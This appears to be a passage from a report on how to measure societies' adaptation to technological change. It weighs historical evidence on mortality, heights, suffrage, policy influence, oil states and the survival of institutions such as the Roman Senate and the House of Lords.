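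The dispute affects the baseline. Szreter blames town governments that would not pay for clean water and decent housing as industry grew. If he is right, the industrial transition caused the deaths, but many of the children would have died anyway if the cause was a new strain of disease. Stockholm hardly grew in the first half of the century, yet deaths among its young children also rose. Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor (2018), in *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866*, use cholera deaths to judge how badly sewage had contaminated each town's water. They find that water in northern industrial towns was not especially contaminated, and that faster-growing towns ran no greater risk.

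The starting date matters as much as the cause. By 1850 infant mortality in Liverpool and Manchester was no higher than it had been in small market towns a century earlier. Health in early industrial Britain appears to have improved when compared with 1750, but to have made no progress for fifty years when compared with 1820.

### When the average falls but no place gets worse

Part of the stagnation may come from people moving. Suppose that newborns in the countryside can expect to live 42 years and newborns in towns 30. If 20 per cent of births are in towns, the national average is

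0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 30 = 39.6 years.

If half of births are in towns, it is

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 30 = 36 years.

The average has fallen by 3.6 years, though no place has become less healthy. Demographers call this a composition effect. The historian Robert Woods thought it explained much of what happened in Britain. Over half the British population lived in settlements of at least 2,500 people by 1851, and about 80 per cent did by the 1890s.

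Such a fall reflects a real loss. In this example, when a family moves from the village to the town, each child born there has a life expectancy twelve years lower than if the family had stayed. If factories drew the family to town, the loss is a harm of the transition, whether or not the family thought the wages made up for it. Local death rates can also rise as towns grow, because a larger population can support more frequent epidemics and children catch diseases at younger ages.

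By the same arithmetic, health can improve while the average stays flat. To keep the national figure at 39.6 with half of births in towns, life expectancy in the towns would have to rise from 30 to 37.2, assuming nothing changed in the countryside. Britain's average was roughly flat while its towns grew quickly, so some places must have become healthier, or at least the gap between town and country must have narrowed. A fair assessment therefore requires life expectancy for each kind of place as well as the share of people living there.

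### Shorter Americans, or shorter soldiers?

American men born in the decades before the Civil War grew up in a fast-growing economy but seem to have ended up shorter than the previous generation. In military records, the average height of native-born white men falls from about 173.5 cm for those born in 1830 to a little under 171 cm for those born in 1860. Economic historians call this the antebellum puzzle, because higher incomes should have meant more food and better health.

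Death rates also rose in the second quarter of the century in New York, Boston, New Orleans and Philadelphia, though apparently not in Baltimore. One explanation is that trade drew farming districts into national markets, which spread infections and led families to sell food they would once have eaten. English soldiers also became shorter during industrialisation, by up to 2 cm. Pamuk and van Zanden report possible causes including more expensive protein, crowded towns, wider inequality and harder work.

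But before conscription, armies measured only the men who chose to enlist, and that choice depended on what other work they could get. Suppose that half of a country's young men grew up well fed and average 172 cm, while the other half average 166 cm. If both groups enlist at the same rate, the average soldier is 169 cm tall. If better civilian jobs then make the taller group half as likely to enlist, the average falls to (172 + 2 × 166) / 3, or 168 cm. The population appears to be getting shorter in the army's records, though nobody's height has changed. Economic growth can produce this effect by improving the alternatives to enlisting.

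*Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz, 2017) argues that this problem undermines much of the evidence. They reviewed more than 150 studies and found that declining heights appear mainly in samples that people had entered by choice or circumstance. They also devised a simple test for selection, based on the fact that men have stopped growing by 25. Men born in the same year should have the same average height whether a recruiter measured them at 25 or at 30. If the average depends on the year of measurement, the kind of man who enlisted must have changed. They found strong evidence of selection when they applied the test to four samples behind the puzzle. *Caveat Lector*, a companion paper, finds the same in records of prisoners, freed slaves and college students.

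The test can detect selection but can't measure how much of the decline in height it explains. To estimate that, researchers have linked Union Army recruits to census records, which also cover men who did not enlist, and modelled who enlisted. After this correction, American men born in 1860 were still about 1.6 cm shorter than those born in 1832, though the estimated trend between those years changed. The death rates also do not depend on who enlisted.

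Conscripts' heights provide another check, because conscription usually meant measuring nearly all young men. French and Swedish conscripts grew taller through most of the nineteenth century, as Bodenhorn and colleagues would expect, but Dutch conscripts became shorter between the mid-1830s and the mid-1850s, even though the economy was doing well. The Swedish case is hard for anyone to explain, because more young children were dying in the middle of the century while those who survived grew taller. Some of the American decline was probably real, but the original figures exaggerate it.

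### Longer lives without matching growth

Health can also improve much faster than income. In Pamuk and van Zanden's figures for 1820 to 1870, the country with the fastest growth of these four gained the least in life expectancy.

| | Growth in output per head | Life expectancy, 1820 | Life expectancy, 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 87% | 40 | 41 |
| France | 53% | 37 | 42 |
| Netherlands | 51% | 32 | 37 |
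| Sweden | 39% | 37 | 45 |

The figures show how poorly one measure can predict the other over fifty years, although four countries are not enough to show that growth is bad for health, and Britain had started ahead. England's earlier history is similar. Life expectancy fell by seven or eight years between the late sixteenth and late seventeenth centuries and remained low until the middle of the eighteenth, despite comparatively high real wages. It then rose during early industrialisation, partly because inoculation and later vaccination controlled smallpox, although output per head was growing slowly.

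In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against national income per head for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period, people in richer countries lived longer, and extra income was associated with the largest gains in life expectancy in the poorest countries. This relationship is now called the Preston curve. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) redrew the curve with later data and found that health outside the rich countries was still strongly correlated with income.

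Preston's more surprising result was that the whole curve had moved upwards. A country in the 1930s needed almost three times the income it needed in the 1960s to reach a given life expectancy between 40 and 60. Life expectancy could therefore rise because a country got richer and moved along the curve, or because the curve itself rose. Suppose a country's income doubled while its life expectancy went from 40 to 56. If doubling income added four years on the old curve, the other twelve years came from the shift. Preston estimated that rising income accounted for only 10 to 25 per cent of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s.

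Better schooling and food might have explained the rest, so Preston later added literacy and nutrition to the comparison, using data for 36 countries around 1940 and 120 around 1970. *Mortality and development revisited* reports that poorer countries still gained 8.8 years of life expectancy that none of these factors explained. Preston credited medical progress, which is plausible because antibiotics and mass vaccination arrived in this period, but the 8.8 years also include the effect of anything else the comparison omits.

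A technology's effect on life expectancy is hard to judge when other causes of longer life arrive at the same time. In a country that took up electricity between 1940 and 1970, life expectancy probably rose a great deal, but many of the extra years came from medicines introduced in the same period. The right baseline is a similar country that got the medicines without the electricity, and such countries are hard to find.

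Life expectancy in Britain began its long rise in the 1870s and by 1914 was about twelve years higher than in the mid-nineteenth century, according to *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910*. Cities spent much more on water and sewers in those decades. Szreter and Mooney give most of the credit to such public measures, while Davenport gives more to the decline of scarlet fever. Even on Davenport's account, economic growth alone did not produce the improvement.

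### Long lives and who decides

Life expectancy counts a year of illness the same as a year of health. It also doesn't measure how much say people have in how they live, so a population whose rulers feed and vaccinate it well can score as high as one that governs itself.

Under England's Poor Law, every parish paid for poor relief through a property tax. In *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, Szreter credits this system with helping to make the English the first nation to stop dying of famine, by the seventeenth century. Only about a fifth of men could vote for the Parliament that cut relief in 1834, so most of the people the law protected had no vote to defend it. By Maw's figures, life expectancy in England and Wales was 41 years in 1826 and 40 in 1850, so someone who looked only at those numbers would hardly notice that the poor had lost this protection.

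## Political inclusion

Political inclusion is how much say a country's adults have in how they are governed. Researchers measure it in three main ways. They count the adults who are allowed to vote, ask experts to rate the country's politics, or check whether policy follows what ordinary people want. A country can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Who may vote

The share of adults who have the right to vote is the simplest measure and goes back furthest. Our World in Data's *Share of population with suffrage* gives estimates from 1789 onwards, taken from the research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem). A country where all men but no women may vote scores 50 per cent. The figure covers only legal rights, so it misses anything officials do in practice to stop people from voting.

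V-Dem's suffrage score doesn't measure whether the vote is worth having. In *Inside the V-Dem Rankings*, a critique of the project, Babones points out that 174 countries get the maximum score, including China, Iran and North Korea. North Korean adults can vote, but the ballot usually lists a single approved candidate.

The denominator is also a problem, because in independent countries V-Dem counts adult citizens. Read literally, that excludes anyone the law does not treat as a citizen, such as enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War or the foreign workers who outnumber citizens in several Gulf states today.

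### Expert ratings

V-Dem's electoral democracy index combines suffrage (S) with four other components: whether voters elect the officials who govern (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), and freedom of expression with independent sources of information (X). Each runs from 0 to 1. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula as

index = ½ (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4).

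The first half multiplies the components, so a zero on any of them makes that half zero. The second half is a weighted average, so strength on one component can make up for weakness on another. Coppedge and colleagues see merit in both approaches. Voting rights matter little if the count is fraudulent, but people without a vote are still better off if they can strike, organise and read independent newspapers, as Swiss women could before 1971.

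A country with perfect scores except that no woman may vote would have an index of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9375, or about 0.72. A country with full suffrage and elected officials, but only 0.1 on each of the other components, would score about 0.16. The index fixes the worst fault of the suffrage measure, but it can hide the exclusion of many adults. According to V-Dem, the United States fell from 0.84 in 2024 to 0.74 in 2025, with little or no change in suffrage or the conduct of elections. Its score is now about the same as that of the hypothetical country where women can't vote. A measure of how many adults have a say should give these two countries very different scores.

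Typically five or more experts rate each indicator. Babones objects that nearly all the differences between countries come from these ratings, because most countries get full marks on the two legal components. That is true, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure press freedom without judgement. Coppedge and colleagues tried several alternative formulas, and the results correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with the official version, so the choice of formula affects rankings less than one might expect. But the alternatives give different average scores, so the choice can change when a country crosses a given threshold.

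### Does policy follow what people want?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence directly. Using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to US federal policy, they estimated support for each change among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also scored the positions of powerful interest groups and checked whether each change happened within four years.

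Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens predicted policy when tested alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they added the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups to the same regression, that coefficient dropped to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy.

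Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same policies, which makes it hard to separate their influence with a regression. Their preferences have a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, applied the method to simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4. In more than a fifth of trials, the method still estimated their influence at essentially zero.

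*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, compares how often the rich and the middle class got their way on policy. The rich had an advantage but were far from dominant. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of the policies examined. In the 185 disagreements, the rich won 98 times and the middle class 87. The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted, with 37 per cent of the changes that only they favoured going through, compared with 26 per cent of those that only the middle class favoured.

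The newest critique is of Gilens's earlier method, which used only policies where support differed by more than ten percentage points between income groups. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this choice produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears in the combined data. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

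| Support among the poor | Chance of adoption, policies the rich like more | Chance of adoption, policies the poor like more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | – | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | – | 35% | 35% |

In both columns, twenty more points of support among the poor raise the chance of adoption by ten points, but in the average, their support seems to make no difference. At the same level of support, policies that the rich like more are still more likely to be adopted. Enns doubts that this gives the rich an advantage, because it also holds for policies that most rich people oppose.

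When Enns simulated a government that ignored the poor completely, the corrected method still indicated that policy responded to them, because their views overlap so much with everyone else's. He therefore does not claim to have shown that the poor have influence. He thinks the best anyone can do with these data is analyze the public as a whole, and on that basis public opinion and interest groups predict policy about equally well.

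The statistician Andrew Gelman wonders in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026) how much this changes the political picture. The "affluent" in the data had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so the dispute is not about billionaires, who Enns agrees probably have far more influence.

Gilens's *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to an earlier critique by Enns, distinguishes having influence from getting the policies one wants. The distinction seems right to members of either camp, and it matters a great deal for judging a transition. People who get their way only because a powerful group agrees with them will stop getting it when that group's interests change, but until then their record of wins looks the same as real influence. The claim that ordinary Americans have almost no influence has not held up to criticism,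 but its critics haven't established how much influence ordinary Americans do have. The question is even harder to answer for earlier transitions because there are no opinion polls from periods such as Britain in 1832.

### Why technology might widen inclusion

Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) traces many political rights to war. Rulers needed money and men to fight, and both had to come from their subjects. Taking them by force was expensive and provoked revolts, so rulers bargained, and over time the bargains included parliaments, legal protections and public services. Industrial technology could strengthen subjects' bargaining position, because mass armies needed millions of soldiers, as well as factories to supply them, and factories needed workers who turned up and, increasingly, could read.

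Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed a different mechanism in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, elites give up power because they fear revolution. Simply paying people off wouldn't be enough, because everyone knows the payments will probably stop once the danger passes.

Suppose that redistribution is worth £10 a year to a worker and a revolution, after its costs, £4 a year. If workers can threaten the elite only one year in five, they can expect redistribution only in those years, an average of £2 a year, so they would do better to revolt. A promise of redistribution would not prevent the revolution, but giving workers the vote would, because it makes the £10 permanent. If workers can threaten the elite four years in five, temporary payments average £8 a year, and the elite can keep its monopoly of power. Acemoglu and Robinson's model therefore implies,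 oddly, that a constant threat may bring welfare payments without the vote. They thought this helped to explain Imperial Germany.

Neither mechanism implies that new technology always favours inclusion. The effect depends on whom the technology strengthens and by how much. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) models a contest in which the state and the rest of society both invest in their own strength. When the two are evenly matched, each keeps investing to avoid falling behind. When one is far ahead, the other gives up, which leaves the leader with less reason to invest. A technology that strengthens the state can therefore help a country whose state is weak, but push a balanced one into despotism.

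### The British vote, 1832 to 1928

Britain is the obvious test case because it industrialised first and widened the vote in stages. The table shows years since 1760, a conventional start date for industrialisation.

| Act | Years after 1760 | Main groups to gain the vote | Approximate share of adults with the vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 72 | Middle-class men in towns, some tenant farmers | 9% (England and Wales) |
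| 1867 | 107 | Working men in towns | 16% |
| 1884 | 124 | Working men in the countryside | Over 25% |
| 1918 | 158 | Nearly all other men, most women over 30 | 75% |
| 1928 | 168 | Women on the same terms as men | Nearly 100% |

The Open University's *Parliamentary reform* puts the electorate of England and Wales after 1832 at about 650,000, or 18 per cent of adult men. The first row shows half that percentage. The figures for 1867 and 1884 are rougher and come from *The history of voting rights*, a teaching resource from The Politics Teacher.

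It is also uncertain how much the 1832 Act enlarged the electorate. The Open University puts the number of voters before the Act at 366,000, which makes the increase 78 per cent. Roy Jenkins's biography of Gladstone, quoted by The Victorian Web, puts it at 435,000, which makes the increase 50 per cent. Nobody can settle which is right because Britain had no register of voters before the Act, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reform Acts*. The electorate looks smaller when expressed as a percentage of the whole population. *How many people could vote in the UK* (Spychal, 2026) calculates that women and people under 21, none of whom could vote, made up around 75 per cent of the population.

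Legal rights also overstate the influence of early voters. They voted in public until the Ballot Act of 1872, so a landlord could find out how his tenants had voted.

By this measure, Britain adapted very slowly. In 1840, eighty years after industrialisation began, more than nine in ten adults could not vote, and most still could not in 1910. Real wages had been growing for more than twenty-five years before many urban workers could vote, so the vote cannot explain why wages started to rise.

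Fear of revolution explains the 1832 Reform Act fairly well. The House of Lords blocked the bill until riots broke out in several cities, and then gave way. In 1866 a reform meeting in Hyde Park ended in clashes with the police, and the next Reform Act followed a year later. But the Chartists, who demanded votes for all men, gathered millions of signatures between 1838 and 1848, and Parliament rejected their petitions each time. If this is explained by saying that the government felt able to suppress them, then any unrest that fails can be dismissed as too weak to test the theory. The Acts of 1884 and 1928 passed without any comparable threat, and competition between the parties probably explains them better.

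Of the dates when Britain extended the vote, 1918 best fits the explanation that the state depended on soldiers. Britain had introduced conscription in 1916, and the 1918 Act gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men who had served in the war from the age of 19. The explanation fits women less well, because many of the women who had made shells in the munitions factories were under 30 and did not get the vote. According to Modern History Review, Parliament set the age limit because women voters would otherwise have outnumbered men. As for educated workers, Parliament gave many urban workers the vote in 1867, three years before it began to build a national system of elementary schools.

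Evidence from other countries further weakens the link between industry and the vote. France gave nearly all men the vote in 1848, when it had much less industry than Britain. New Zealand, which lived mainly from farming, gave women the vote in 1893, while Switzerland, which was rich and industrial, did not do so until 1971. Industrialisation may have helped to widen the vote in Britain, but it was not necessary for a wider vote and did not quickly produce one.

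### Growth with exclusion

The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney built in 1793, separated cotton fibre from its seeds. Doing this by hand had taken so long that the variety of cotton that grew across most of the American South was hardly worth planting. With the machine, planters wanted many more people to grow and pick the crop. The number of enslaved people counted in the United States census rose from about 698,000 in 1790 to about 3.95 million in 1860. By then cotton made up more than half of the country's exports.

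Even in this case, the conclusion depends on what one counts. The number of enslaved people rose more than fivefold, but their share of the population fell from about 18 per cent to 13 because the free population grew even faster. In the same decades, most states dropped their property requirements for white male voters. A count of white male voters would show a great advance in inclusion, but it would leave out the free Black men who were losing the vote in states such as North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

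The baseline also needs care, because the enslaved population grew mostly through births and would have grown even without the gin. There is a stronger case that cotton made slavery far more profitable and spread it into new territory while the northern states were gradually abolishing it. No one knows how long slavery would have lasted in the South without cotton.

Slavery in the American South is a problem for the theory that states include the people they depend on. The Southern economy depended very heavily on enslaved workers, yet they had no political rights. Dependence gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold what others need from them. Slaveholders used violence, with the law's backing, to stop enslaved people from withholding their labor.

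After the Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote and then lost it while the region was industrialising. Cotton mills spread through the Carolinas and Georgia, and Birmingham, Alabama, grew into a centre of iron and steel. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. In 1898 it adopted a constitution that required voters to pass a literacy test or own property, but exempted men who had been able to vote at the start of 1867, along with their sons and grandsons. Hardly any Black men qualified. By 1904 the state had 1,342 registered Black voters.

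A purely legal measure would capture only part of this exclusion. V-Dem tries to estimate how many people a literacy or property rule excludes, but its suffrage figure does not count people excluded because a registrar passes a white applicant and fails a Black one with the same education. National figures also obscure the loss in Louisiana, because the state held less than 2 per cent of the American population. Output per head kept rising, so it did not reflect the loss.

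Industry did eventually help indirectly. From the 1910s, factories in northern cities recruited Black Southerners, who could vote once they had moved, but most of those who stayed in the South had to wait for the federal Voting Rights Act of 1965.

### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a source such as oil, which yields a large income with little work by its citizens. These states are the closest existing example of a government that does not need its people to be productive. Suppose two governments each spend £100 a year, and one raises £80 of it from taxes on wages while the other raises £5. A strike that halves taxable wages costs the first government £40 and the second £2.50, so the second has much less reason to bargain with the strikers.

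Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's score on a ten-point democracy scale with its oil exports as a share of the economy, allowing for income, religion and its democracy score five years earlier. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points.

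Ross found at least some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, which reduces public demand for political representation. They can also afford more police and soldiers. And oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the schooling and skilled jobs that helped people elsewhere to organise. The third explanation is the most relevant to technology, because it implies that growth widens political inclusion only when it changes people's education and work.

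*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, challenged the finding that oil makes countries less democratic. Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, and monarchs ruled much of the Gulf before anyone drilled there. So Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared producers with neighbours that had few resources, to estimate what would have happened without them. They found no harmful effect on democracy, and in many of their tests resources were associated with more of it.

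The main reply, *The Big Oil Change* (2014) by Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross, argues that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. An analysis that pools two centuries therefore mostly covers years in which the mechanism could hardly have worked. When Andersen and Ross split Haber and Menaldo's own data at around 1980, they found that oil did hold back democracy in the later period. In another 2014 reply, David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark separated two questions that earlier work had combined. They found that reliance on resources makes a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy, but found no sign that it brings down existing democracies.

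Oil money has probably helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, though the size of the effect is uncertain. It seems to do much less damage where people already had a say in government. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the revenue.

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) use rentier states as a warning about governments that come to depend on AI taxes. They write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are well off by world standards and live about as long as people in many rich democracies. The error makes the problem look easier to spot than it is, because both countries would pass on measures of income and health and fail only on political inclusion.

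Kuwait shows that oil alone does not determine how politically inclusive a country is. From 1963 it had an elected parliament that could question and remove ministers, even though oil paid for nearly everything the state did. The emir suspended that parliament in 2024, and according to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem's 2026 report counts Kuwait among ten countries newly moving towards autocracy. The list also includes Britain and the United States, so oil can hardly be the only cause of such moves.

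Gulf states are also an imperfect comparison for a state that needs no human work, because they need a great deal of it. Foreigners do much of this work, usually on permits that depend on an employer, and the government can deport them if they protest. They are freer to leave than enslaved people were, but they too do essential work without gaining a say in government. The rulers also need soldiers, police and officials, who are mostly human and can refuse an order.

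## The survival of institutions

Britain kept its Parliament, courts and established Church throughout industrialisation, although most British adults had no vote until 1918. Many people would take that continuity as a sign that the country coped. Survival is also a practical measure because historians can usually date the end of a parliament or a dynasty, even in periods that left no wage records, and the collapse of a state tends to hurt many people at once. However, it is hard to define what has to survive for a society to count as having adapted.

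Political scientists use "institution" for a lasting set of rules, norms or procedures that shapes how people behave. An institution may survive in the sense that it keeps its name, or its rules about who belongs and what they can do. It may keep its function, such as trying criminals or approving taxes, even under different rules. Or it may keep its power, meaning that its members' wishes affect what happens as much as they did before.

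Names and rules are easy to check, but power is not. One approach is to compare how often proposals go through with and without the institution's support:

power = P(adopted | institution in favour) − P(adopted | institution against).

The score runs from 0, for a chamber that everyone ignores, to 1, for a chamber that decides every question. Open disagreement may be too rare to calculate a meaningful score. British monarchs can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but the last to do so was Queen Anne in 1708. Three centuries of approval could mean that monarchs have no power, or that they are so powerful that ministers never dare to submit an unwelcome bill. Historians can't tell which is true from the count of bills, so they rule out the second explanation using what they know about British politics.

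In *The Cabinet*, the opening chapter of his 1867 book on the English constitution, Walter Bagehot divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which win people's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. Queen Victoria headed the dignified part and the prime minister the efficient one. Bagehot thought people misdescribed their government because it had changed on the inside while looking the same, so they kept repeating phrases that had been true in their fathers' time.

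Bagehot thought the dignified parts of the constitution were useful because a government has to gain authority before it can use any, and people obey what is old and familiar more readily than what is new. He put much of this down to the ignorance of the lower classes. That explanation is snobbish, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it. If old forms make people easier to govern, new rulers have a reason to preserve them, and an institution can last for centuries because it is useful to those rulers.

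### The Roman Senate

The Roman Senate is one of the clearest examples of an institution that kept its form after losing its power, although it is not a case of adaptation in this report's sense, because no new technology brought it down. Augustus became sole ruler of Rome after decades of civil war. According to Tacitus, in *The End of the Republic*, he gradually took over the functions of the Senate, the magistrates and the laws, and nobody opposed him, because the boldest nobles were dead and the rest were benefiting from the new order.

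Augustus and his successors kept the old offices. Cassius Dio wrote in his *Roman History*, in the early third century, that all but one of them still existed, but that the emperor's wishes decided everything. Romans detested the title of king, so emperors took on republican powers instead. They numbered their years in office by the power of a tribune, which in theory they received again each year.

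The Roman Senate gained legal powers under the emperors. Its decrees, which under the Republic had been advice that magistrates usually followed, became binding law, and it took over elections and criminal trials from the popular assemblies. But most bills now came from the emperor or his supporters, and senators who disliked a bill typically stayed home on the day of the vote. Augustus had set a quorum of 400, which the Senate later had to lower because so many members were absent. Attendance would have been a better measure of the Senate than its legal powers, which grew as its real power declined.

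The Senate outlasted the western emperors and for a while regained some authority under the kings who replaced them. Its last known decree dates from about 533. The Gothic king Athalaric ordered this decree against bribery in papal elections and wanted the text on a marble tablet outside St Peter's (Pearse 2023, *The last known senatus consultum of the Roman senate*). Oppedisano dates the Senate's loss of any capacity to act in public affairs to the same century. By 630 its meeting house was a church. *The Demise of the Senate* (Salzman 2021) treats the end of the Senate and its aristocracy as the final "fall" of Rome, which puts that fall well over a century after the last western emperor and more than six centuries after Augustus took power.

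The end of the Senate's rule may not have been a loss for most people. Tacitus was a senator and critical of the emperors, but he concedes that the provinces did not mind the change. Under the Senate they had suffered from the rivalries of leading men and the greed of officials, and the laws had given them little protection.

### Landowners and the House of Lords

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, open with another puzzle of this kind, the survival of a chamber of hereditary aristocrats in a democracy. They distinguish four ways in which institutions change:

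- In displacement, new rules replace the old ones.
- In layering, reformers add new rules on top of the old ones, as when a government offers school vouchers alongside neighbourhood schools.
- In drift, the rules stay the same but changing circumstances alter their effect. Japan's ruling party long avoided redrawing electoral districts while people moved to the cities, so rural votes came to count for more.
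- In conversion, people put the same rules to a new use. The YMCA, founded with a religious mission, became a general community organisation.

Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of institutional change to depend on whether defenders of the existing rules can block reform and on how open those rules are to interpretation.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
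| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

Only displacement removes the old rules, so a researcher who checks whether a country's old rules are still in force will miss layering, conversion and drift, however much they have changed who decides what. Drift is especially easy to miss because nobody has to pass a law or announce anything. Mahoney and Thelen think monarchies lost their powers largely in this way, as kings repeatedly failed to defend the old arrangements against rising parliaments.

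At the start of the Industrial Revolution, the landowners who filled the House of Lords owned most of Britain's capital and controlled its government, but within one or two centuries they were a minor force. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) uses their decline to argue against the view that humans will stay in charge of an AI economy because they will own it. Millidge argues that the best returns came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and that newcomers built most of them. Landowners also knew what a field was worth to a farmer but not to a manufacturer, so they could not charge rents high enough to capture the gains.

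Even a modest shortfall in a group's growth relative to the country's compounds over generations. Suppose landowning families begin with all of a country's wealth, and in each generation the total doubles while the families' wealth grows by half. After five generations, the country's wealth has grown 32-fold and the families' wealth 7.6-fold. The families are far richer than their ancestors but own only 24 per cent of the country's wealth. Britain seems to have followed a milder version of this pattern. The share of national income that went to rents fell by more than half between 1770 and 1860, but national income grew several-fold, so landowners as a group collected more rent than before.

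A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived, and asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Both have a point, and Millidge thinks that many aristocrats' descendants live better than they would have without industry. The British case suggests that a ruling class can lose its dominance peacefully while growing richer. It is weaker evidence about owners who stay entirely outside the new economy, because many British aristocrats invested in mines, canals and railways.

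The law was slower to reflect the political decline of the Lords. Bagehot was calling it a "subordinate assembly" in the 1860s, and Lord Salisbury, who left office in 1902, was the last prime minister to run a government from it. But the Lords kept the legal power to reject any bill, and in November 1909 they used it to reject the Liberal government's budget. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, whose speech appears in *Proceedings in Parliament (1909-32)*, granted that they had a technical right to do so but argued that long-standing convention forbade it. The right still mattered in practice, since it took two general elections and a threat to create hundreds of new peers to overcome the Lords' resistance. UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911*, a short history of the crisis, records that the Lords accepted the limits on their power by 131 votes to 114.

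Under the *Parliament Act 1911*, bills on tax and spending could become law without the Lords' consent a month after reaching them. The Lords could delay most other bills for up to two years, reduced to one year in 1949 (UK Parliament). The Act's preamble promised to replace the House at some later date with one on a "popular instead of hereditary basis". More than a century later, the House of Lords is still unelected. Parliament removed most of the hereditary peers in 1999 and ended the exception for the rest from 29 April 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026). According to the House of Lords Library, 85 of them remained that March, and 29 received life peerages that let them stay or return.

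When each institution failed to survive therefore depends on the meaning one picks.

| What has to survive | Roman Senate | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Gone by about 630 | Still in use |
| Rules | From about 300, emperors no longer needed its consent even in theory | Veto over most bills lost in 1911, last hereditary seats in 2026 |
| Function | Last known decree in about 533 | Shifted towards revising bills during the twentieth century |
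| Power | Mostly lost under Augustus, after 27 BC | Second to the Commons by the 1860s |

Mahoney and Thelen take a fairly positive view of the House of Lords, which by 2006 was known for defending civil liberties. The House probably survived because it gave up power gradually, and the country may be better off with a weak House than a strong one. A measure would give the wrong result here if it counted the loss of power as a failure to adapt, or the survival of the name as a success for the aristocracy.

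### Governments that fell while people did better

The shogunate, the military government of the Tokugawa family, had ruled Japan since 1603. In 1853 the United States sent steam warships to demand that the country open up. Fifteen years later, rebellious lords and samurai overthrew the shogunate in the name of the emperor. The new Meiji government abolished the feudal domains and the samurai's hereditary stipends, and the country built railways, cotton mills and a conscript army. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's income per head nearly doubled between 1870 and 1913. In China, where the Qing dynasty survived until 1912, his estimates show almost no growth over the same period.

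If the measure is whether the government survived, China adapted to industrial technology better than Japan did, which is absurd as a judgment of how their people fared. Two countries are too few to show that the fall of a government helps growth. China had also lived through the Taiping rebellion, which killed perhaps twenty million people, and its dynasty survived partly because that suited foreign powers.

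It is also unclear whether Japan's institutions fell. The shoguns had formally held office from the emperor, and the last of them handed his authority back in 1867, before the fighting began. Japan thus kept its oldest institution, the monarchy, which had reigned for centuries without governing. In Bagehot's terms, the rebels used the dignified part of the constitution (the emperor) to replace the efficient part (the shogunate). The monarchy mattered a great deal despite having no power of its own, because people would obey orders given in its name. Most of them gained no say in those orders, since only about one person in a hundred could vote in Japan's first national election in 1890.

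The fall of Rome in the West is a more extreme case, because no comparable state took its place. Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, argues that large states have often depended on extracting wealth from their subjects and that ordinary people sometimes gained when those states broke up. Part of the evidence is that people grew taller after Rome fell. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005) assembled more than 9,000 height estimates covering two thousand years of European history and found that heights stagnated under the Empire and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. Skeletons from central Italy also show that people were shorter in the Roman period than before or after it.

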